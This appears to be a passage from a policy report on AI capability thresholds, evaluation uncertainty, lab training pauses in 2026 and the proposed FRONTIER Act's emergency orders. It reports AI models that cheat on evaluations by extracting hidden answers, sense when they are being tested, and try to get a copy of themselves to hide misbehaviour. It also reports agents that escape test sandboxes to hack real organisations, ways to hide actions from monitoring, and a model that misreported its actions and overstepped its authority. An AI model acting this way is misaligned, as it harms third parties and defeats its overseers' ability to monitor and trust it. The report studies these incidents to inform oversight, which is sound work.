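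The new measures included classifiers, which monitor users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. They also included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company had begun preparing these measures after its previous model, which did not need them. Without that preparation, the second rule would have meant a delay.

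Anthropic also later wrote that implementing ASL-3 had placed a reasonable burden on its operations. When tests can't settle whether a model has reached a threshold, a company will more readily assume that it has if this means adding a classifier than if it means halting training. This episode is therefore weak evidence that developers would make the same assumption at a threshold that required them to stop.

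### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026, Anthropic had concluded that capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes weren't a strong argument that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported an extensive wet-lab trial, but the result was ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

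Anthropic could resolve the doubt for itself by adding safeguards, but persuading others was harder. It had hoped to use evidence that a model had reached a threshold to urge governments and competitors to act, but admitted that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case". This is a problem for Christiano's conditional pause, which depends on using measurements to convince people who do not already agree.

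Anthropic now has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and help with novel ones (CB-2). In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic added protections related to both thresholds.

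To conclude that a model has crossed the CB-2 threshold, a company needs evidence of nearly the whole process of developing a new weapon, which it cannot ethically test, but it needs to identify only one missing or doubtful step to conclude that the model has not. An honest company will therefore tend to conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold, and any safeguards it adds anyway are voluntary.

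### Would intermediate warning levels help?

A developer could keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels below them, based on results it can collect. A level might depend on how much time AI saves a novice at one difficult step, or how often a person has to correct the model. The developer would announce in advance which safeguards each result requires, which would make it harder to reinterpret a result after seeing it.

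For example, a warning level might trigger when AI lets novices succeed at cell culture at least five days sooner. The models in the wet-lab trial would have triggered it, even though the trial found no benefit on its main measure. But it would be a poor warning level because more than half of the participants without AI also mastered cell culture. A level tied to DNA assembly or virus production, where most participants failed, would be a better measure of the danger.

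Google already uses an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the company's "early warning alert threshold" in March 2025. Google thought that revised versions might reach the full threshold within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. The warning served its purpose, but Google itself had set the level, run the test and chosen the response.

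It can also be unclear whether a model has reached a warning level, as METR found with Anthropic's early warning for AI research. But a mistake does less harm at a warning level than at a red line, since the usual response is to test more and prepare safeguards. That makes it easier to place the burden of proof on the developer when results are unclear.

### When scoring decides the result

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts:

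| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

If a law had set the threshold at 40 hours, the model would have been below it under the first method and above it under the other two. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success overstates the ability that matters for research, since a new scientific problem has no hidden answer to copy. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks.

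METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because the long-term trend and other benchmark scores suggested that the model was not far ahead of existing ones. This conclusion may well be correct, but it was an expert judgement based partly on evidence from OpenAI, the model's developer.

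A regulator could at least set the scoring method before the test, so that a developer could not choose the most convenient score afterwards. The tasks might still be too easy to exploit, however. Repairing the test and running it again would be better, but the release schedule may not leave enough time.

### Why a test can miss an ability

Weak elicitation usually makes a model look safer than it is. In another February 2026 study, novices working with AI scored 28 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, about half of what the latest models score alone. The novices may have used older models, but the gap suggests that people do not always get the best answers out of a system. In the wet-lab trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment.

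*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) asked five AI agents what the next experiment should be at 20 decision points from real laboratory records. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints revealed that the agents had relevant knowledge they had not used. An expert attacker could supply such hints, but a novice would often not know what to ask. A test for CB-2, where the concern is skilled teams, therefore needs stronger elicitation than a test for help to amateurs.

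A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It could then perform below its ability or behave better than it would elsewhere, so the result would not predict what it does in ordinary use. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

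METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared such incidents, since this suggested that the company would notice worse ones. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable, but it makes a regulator's job difficult, because the absence of misbehaviour may not be evidence of safety, even though misbehaviour is evidence of a problem. METR thought that pre-release testing could not resolve this uncertainty without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

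Even a well-run test needs a clear threshold. Anthropic published a new threshold for AI research in February 2026 and clarified it in April after readers found the wording unclear, according to its page on the policy. The company also judges whether its own models have reached the threshold, so when the wording is unclear, it can settle doubtful cases in its own favour, perhaps without noticing.

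### Can outside evaluators fix this?

An outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to want a particular answer, but it still depends on the developer for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and says the review did not lead it to change any conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

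*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance to show how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information and assess the company as a whole. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues do not think the top two levels are feasible yet.

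They want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking the company's, and they want findings to lapse when the system changes. To protect independence, auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models and might gain from more auditing, though the proposed safeguards would restrict those organisations too.

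Industry funding of tests is a persistent problem. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, so companies could supply two-thirds of the total. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped to fund the wet-lab trial and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, though Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design. A compulsory levy on all developers, paid out by a public agency, would weaken the link between a company's money and its own test results.

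Outside evaluators can correct a developer's bias, but their independence does not make the science more certain. An auditor with no ties to any company would have found the same interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Evaluators need larger trials and harder tests to reduce the uncertainty about whether a model has reached the bar.

### What could a court or agency treat as proof?

The easiest evidence to accept is a developer's own finding that its model has reached a threshold, such as Anthropic's on CB-1, because the developer had a commercial reason to find otherwise. But if such findings lead straight to a halt or a fine, companies will make fewer of them.

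Civil courts usually decide disputes by asking whether a claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than the 95 percent level that scientists use. In their later analysis, Hong and colleagues put the probability that AI improved completion of the core tasks at 77.8 percent. A court might accept this as proof that the models gave some help, even though the main comparison showed no significant difference. The figure would not prove that the help was "significant", as a company's threshold requires, and the developer would object that the researchers had chosen the analysis after the fact.

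To show that a model is below a threshold, an agency could require a trial in which the whole interval lies below it. The wet-lab result would meet that requirement if the threshold were a quadrupling of success but not if it were a doubling, and only for the mid-2025 models in the trial. By a standard sample-size formula, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. Even if the cost rose in proportion from the original $1.9 million, the larger trial would cost about $8 million, which companies that spend far more on training a model could afford.

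How long trials take is a harder problem. Four frontier models came out while the trial was running. Righetti proposes running trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the faster benchmarks that developers apply to each release. He considers this acceptable only where a release is largely reversible. For an open model, the evidence would have to come before release.

An agency that had to prove a model was dangerous would therefore often lose, or win too late. Its position would be stronger if the law required the developer to show that the model is below the threshold. The agency could then reject the developer's case because the trial was too small, the tested model was out of date or the scoring method had changed after the results came in. An outsider with access to the records can check for each of these flaws. Some harmless models would also fail, which is easier to justify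 when failure means adding a classifier than when it means stopping work.

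## What happened when models reached a bar and labs stopped?

In August 2026 OpenAI could no longer show that an unfinished model was below the highest cyber threshold in its safety framework, so it began treating the model as if it might have reached that threshold. It released the model less than four weeks later. By then, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were only testing had broken into other organisations' computers, and both companies had halted some of their training.

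### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's framework has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. In February 2026 the company treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for the first time, as a precaution. By summer it was testing a much stronger model, Astra. OpenAI (2026), in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, announced on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra. It had concluded this the night before, from a few days of internal tests and expert judgement.

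OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark that asks models to build attacks from known flaws. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also found ways through the defences of a hardened browser and operating system. On 1 September, Astra became the first model OpenAI had rated Critical.

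The release began two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called GPT-6 Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber work, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. Other customers got a model with more safety checks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the checks could mistakenly stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

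The threshold stopped some work inside OpenAI. On 7 August the company paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, and a significant number of them were still on hold on 18 August. The company also delayed parts of Astra's development and release. After 3 September, the rating mainly affected who could use which features. By 6 November, according to a headline in Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), OpenAI had launched another model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber.

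This is how an if-then commitment is supposed to work, since it allows a dangerous model once the safeguards are good enough. But OpenAI both set the standard for "good enough" and judged that it had met it. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of succeeding, somebody who made ten would get through at least once about 59 percent of the time. Astra's refusals are only the first layer, and classifiers and checks on risky accounts should make the true figure much lower. A regulator would need a figure for all the layers together, but OpenAI's announcement didn't include one.

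### The harm came in testing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. During the tests, agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

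The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, mostly to look for answers to their test questions, some of which may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. OpenAI connected the alert to the breach the next day.

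The model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a law that applied only at release would never have covered it. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High, one level below Critical. Models of similar scale can differ in ability, and OpenAI's account doesn't include a rating for the research model. Still, the breach is a reason not to assume that a lab that stops at Critical would do no harm.

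Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent analysis of the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the last days of the attack on OpenAI's own network.

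OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found six in which they had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. Anthropic (2026), in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, gives the consequences:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of its production data.
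- Malicious code that Claude Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed anything.

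Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If the runs were independent, a test of 500 runs would have had only about a 2 percent chance of showing this behaviour even once. Companies run their models far more often than that, so they can expect to see behaviour that a small audit before release would miss.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which means making a model behave as intended. Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the tests, had told the models they had no internet access but had left it open by mistake. This explanation understated the models' fault, since Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.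 In a later assessment, the company admitted that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

### Why a capability threshold would not have prevented the breaches

OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns attacks on well-defended systems, but Claude got into the three organisations with basic methods and exploited no complex vulnerabilities. Many earlier models could perhaps have done the same if they had persisted. The outcome depended on whether a model would attack a real target to finish its task and on how well the company had contained it.

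OpenAI later tested for that tendency by recreating the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and putting tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56 percent of the tests that imitated the original conditions. Astra never tried, although it was much more capable.

The UK's AI Security Institute, however, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI and the institute ran different tests, so both findings may be correct. But OpenAI had based its test on an incident it was training its models not to repeat, and good behaviour on that test may not carry over to unfamiliar situations.

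To measure a model's full ability, developers have to remove many safeguards before they know what it can do. The first serious test is therefore risky whatever threshold the model turns out to have reached. A rule requiring developers to isolate models during tests would need a trigger they can check beforehand, such as training compute or the previous model's results. A crude compute threshold works well here because isolating a harmless model during tests costs much less than keeping it off the market.

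Such a duty might include the practices in Anthropic's new guidance for outside testers. By default a test should have no internet access, and the tester should confirm this before each evaluation. The instructions should say which systems the model may attack, and a monitor should end the run and alert a person if the model goes beyond those systems. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices.

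### Theft and internal use

A lab that has stopped training still has the model's weights, which could be stolen. Anthropic judged that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and in April 2026 it began a company-wide security effort that took priority over research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and cut the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems holding weights. The company said that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the three July incidents. But the Hugging Face attack shows that a developer's own agents can get deep into its network, so outside thieves may not be the only threat to the weights.

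The lab may also keep using the model for its own work. OpenAI accepts that its Critical safeguards against unauthorised actions must apply inside the company as well as to customers. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). OpenAI told them that it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity connected with its agents.

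These routes add a condition to Hubinger's argument that stopped labs would pose little danger. He was concerned with whether a model at the threshold was too weak to threaten human survival, and nothing that happened in July contradicts him. But if a stop is also meant to keep other people's computers safe, it must cover testing and internal use as well as training and release.

### What stopped, and what let it start again?

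The companies halted different things for different reasons:

| What stopped | Trigger | Length | Condition for ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI:** reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face breach, with early evidence about Astra adding urgency | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| **OpenAI:** its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
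| **OpenAI:** internal Astra work below the new security standard | OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level | From 7 August, varying by task | Each task meets the standard |
| **OpenAI:** training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A research model got onto the internet on 20 September | 11 days, until 1 October | Security tests, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown |
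| **OpenAI:** release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It misreported its actions and exceeded its authority in internal tests | Shelved in late September | None announced for this version |
| **Anthropic:** cyber evaluations | The breaches it found in July | From 23 July; running again by 31 August | Better isolation, live monitoring and safety practices for outside testers |
| **Anthropic:** higher-risk training environments | The same | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | A new classifier, and manual review for some |
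| **Anthropic:** pretraining of its next model | A decision to require better security and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January | Satisfactory progress by January |

Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. Only the third stop followed directly from a capability threshold. Two others followed a model's behaviour in tests or a company's decision to raise its standards, and the rest followed incidents.

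OpenAI said its August pause was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Pausing training alone would not have prevented another incident like the Hugging Face breach, which happened during evaluations. OpenAI had addressed that risk separately by halting research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)).

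The September pause covered more. In August OpenAI had told staff to halt an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. Mint reports that when the research model got onto the internet on 20 September, an alert came after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. If the alert had top priority, staff missed their deadline by about two hours. Such a rule needs an automatic shutdown as a backup, which OpenAI says it is working towards for severe cases.

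During that pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found weaknesses that let them "reach the live internet". The exercise was worthwhile because OpenAI could then repair the flaws, but a lab that pauses to improve its security will still be running capable models against its own defences. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so outsiders could not question the decision beforehand.

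GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company withholding a finished product. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint reports that OpenAI had made the model more persistent and had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The decision did not involve a capability threshold. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6, and Anthropic released a new model on the day the news broke.

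Anthropic's pause in training environments is easier to connect to a particular danger. A flawed environment can reward a model for cheating, and Anthropic suspected that this had contributed to the July incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments it had found to be open to cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several models already on sale, did not misbehave as much. In April, before it knew of the breaches, Anthropic had frozen changes to its environments for about a month and flagged over 10 percent of the environments for problems. The freeze did not prevent Mythos 5's behaviour, though it may have prevented something worse, as the company believes.

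*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on these measures, treats the pause in training environments as important and the pause in evaluations as minor. It still considers Anthropic's stop smaller than OpenAI's, but this comparison is a guess because Anthropic did not publish how much of its training was affected.

The stops set labs back enough to be more than symbolic. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work being monitored, and later said that the September pause had hurt it competitively. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and argued that pacing means labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). The same article warned that market pressure would affect how long such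 efforts lasted, and listed several people in safety roles who had recently left OpenAI, including its previous head of safety systems. Toner's standard is sensible, but in each case the company under market pressure decided when it had taken enough time.

OpenAI has promised to respond to an unacceptable safety risk, including by "slowing or stopping" work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. This promise is a standard in the legal sense, and it gives outsiders little to check. The stops of 2026 suggest that it can still lead to action, at least after a public breach.

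### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the first of these stops to come before pretraining, when a model acquires most of its basic abilities. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had postponed its next model until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment.

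UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the delay to improve safety and security. It had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It had also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun to train sensitive models on isolated clusters. Smaller research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that this would make up for part of the delay. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

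Anthropic also said it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable (Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). This is a rare limit on internal use, which release rules don't cover. The limit is mild because the rule as reported doesn't prevent researchers from using the previous model in the meantime, so Anthropic should lose less than two weeks of progress.

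The delay came 20 days after the filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The passage announcing the delay gives a "higher standard of alignment and security" as the reason and does not mention the threshold. If the threshold contributed to the decision, Anthropic missed an opportunity to show that one of its commitments had worked.

One sceptical reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a model and would have spent the next weeks on later stages anyway. Another thought that someone inside the company would expose such a pretence. The second reader has a point, particularly as Anthropic had listed its shares on the Nasdaq only 11 days earlier and a false statement could now bring trouble from investors. But the announcement could be accurate even if the delay barely changed the company's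 plans. An outsider would need to see the company's earlier schedule and its use of computing power before and after the decision to tell whether it did.

### How Anthropic's promise to stop changed

By May 2025 Anthropic had replaced its narrow exception for extreme emergencies with the broader clause on competitors' safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

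That exception covers most situations in which a pause would matter. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a few months is not a significant lead, the condition for pausing will rarely be met.

Anthropic's reasons included the ambiguity of its test results. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also said the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. An automatic halt could do this by giving staff a reason to dispute the finding that triggers it, and to work on the safeguards the text requires even if others would reduce the risk more.

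The more basic argument is that one company's pause may not help. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley supposed that Anthropic sees about an 80 percent chance of things going well if it develops the most powerful systems, and 60 percent if somebody else does. If Anthropic continues and has an even chance of leading, the overall probability of a good outcome is 70 percent, compared with 60 percent if it withdraws.

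This calculation assumes that Anthropic's participation doesn't make the race more dangerous. If one more serious competitor makes everyone hurry and lowers both probabilities by 10 points, the chance of a good outcome with Anthropic in the race is 60 percent, and the advantage disappears. The calculation also depends on Anthropic's opinion of its own carefulness, and every lab can hold a similar opinion about itself. If they all reason this way, none of them stops, even if they would all prefer that everyone stopped.

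Critics reply that a promise which lapses under competition gives no protection when it is most needed. Americans for Responsible Innovation included Anthropic when it complained that the leading developers had retreated from or worked around their own commitments. Since January 2026, California has been able to penalise a large developer that does not follow its published framework, so the state might have been able to enforce a firm promise to pause if Anthropic had kept one. Nothing suggests that Anthropic removed the pledge for this reason.

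Anthropic's actions in 2026 give Karnofsky some support. The old pledge had not led to a halt in 2025, when Claude Opus 4 came close to a threshold, because the company had its safeguards ready in time. In 2026, the year it dropped the pledge, Anthropic paused training environments and delayed pretraining its next model. However, it paused the environments after breaches that it had to explain in public, and delayed pretraining when OpenAI had also lost time to its own pauses. Neither step shows what Anthropic would do if a competitor were pulling ahead. The company now argues for a "lawful, verifiable, effective" mechanism to slow the whole industry.

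## On what finding may a government stop a lab?

The American government has forced a frontier developer to suspend models once, in June 2026. It cited national security but published no criterion that other companies could have applied to their own models. In July, members of Congress introduced two bills that would each require a specific finding before the government could stop a lab. Anthropic, which had received the June order, later drafted a third bill.

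### A stop without a stated criterion

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order did not cover American customers, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports.

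Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, with some of them lifted, to a smaller group. According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company said the method was little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

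The worry had some basis, since Anthropic itself had written that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A method that removed all of Fable's safeguards would therefore have made that help available to the public. Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in defending its product, replied that nobody had found such a universal jailbreak, only narrow ones, and that no developer can yet prevent those. It argued that if narrow jailbreaks were enough to justify a recall, the government would have to halt nearly every new release in the industry.

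The end of the suspension also left other developers without a criterion for telling which jailbreak would get their own models suspended. A first round of talks failed, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes its letter telling Anthropic that it no longer needed an export licence. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

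A capability threshold in law would have given both sides specific claims to dispute. The order could have named the ability that made the model dangerous, the safeguard that had failed, and the test the safeguard had to pass before the model returned.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers and verifiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill, numbered H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026), grew out of their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act.

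The *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sorts developers into three tiers. A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started to. A large frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a very large one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Like Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, these tiers depend partly on AI spending, so a well-funded lab with modest sales would still count as large.

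The first two tiers would have much the same duties as in Illinois, including a published framework and a yearly audit for large developers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which no state does.

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, whereas an auditor in Illinois checks whether a company follows its framework. Safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This test sets a risk threshold but doesn't specify a number. For a hypothetical model that brings $4 billion in benefits a year and could cause a catastrophe costing $100 billion, the safeguards would have to keep the chance of that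 catastrophe below 4 percent a year. Verifiers who disagreed about the benefits would arrive at different limits.

The verifier would report at least every six months. The developer would then have two weeks to describe the corrections it had made or planned, and the verifier would have another week to give an opinion on whether they were enough. The bill does not itself oblige the developer to make the corrections, but it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The strength of this stage would depend largely on those rules.

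If the verifier found an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

### The emergency order

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of the model. Covering internal use matters because one of the OpenAI models involved in the July breach of Hugging Face had not been released. An order would also cover modified versions of the model. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would extend to later models trained largely on the suspended model's output, so a developer could not evade it through distillation.

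The procedure has two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but may skip this step if the danger is too imminent to allow it. A final order needs a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the developer asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide. The provisional order lapses no later than 15 April. If the Secretary issues a final order on 14 April, it lapses on 13 July unless the Secretary renews it. Each renewal requires a new finding and lasts up to 90 days, with no limit on the number of renewals.

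The developer could not ask a court to weigh the evidence until 14 April, because judges could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order. The hearing before that date would take place in the department that issued the order. Six weeks is a long time for a company to have its main product off the market, though the June suspension lasted 18 days with no right to a hearing. The federal district court in Washington could set aside a final order that was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

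This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not block other routes for restrictions imposed on other grounds. An administration that wanted to repeat the June order could therefore avoid the bill's tighter controls by claiming a lesser danger, citing national security again and denying that it had alleged an imminent catastrophe.

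A compute threshold also limits the power, so the Secretary could not suspend a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Under Secretary may raise the threshold but not lower it.

### What does "imminent" mean?

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm above roughly the limits in the state laws. The definition therefore requires the risk, not the harm, to be present or impending. On a literal reading, a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would pose a present risk from the day its developer finished it, even if nobody was likely to attempt an attack for years. The Secretary could then act almost as early as under a capability threshold.

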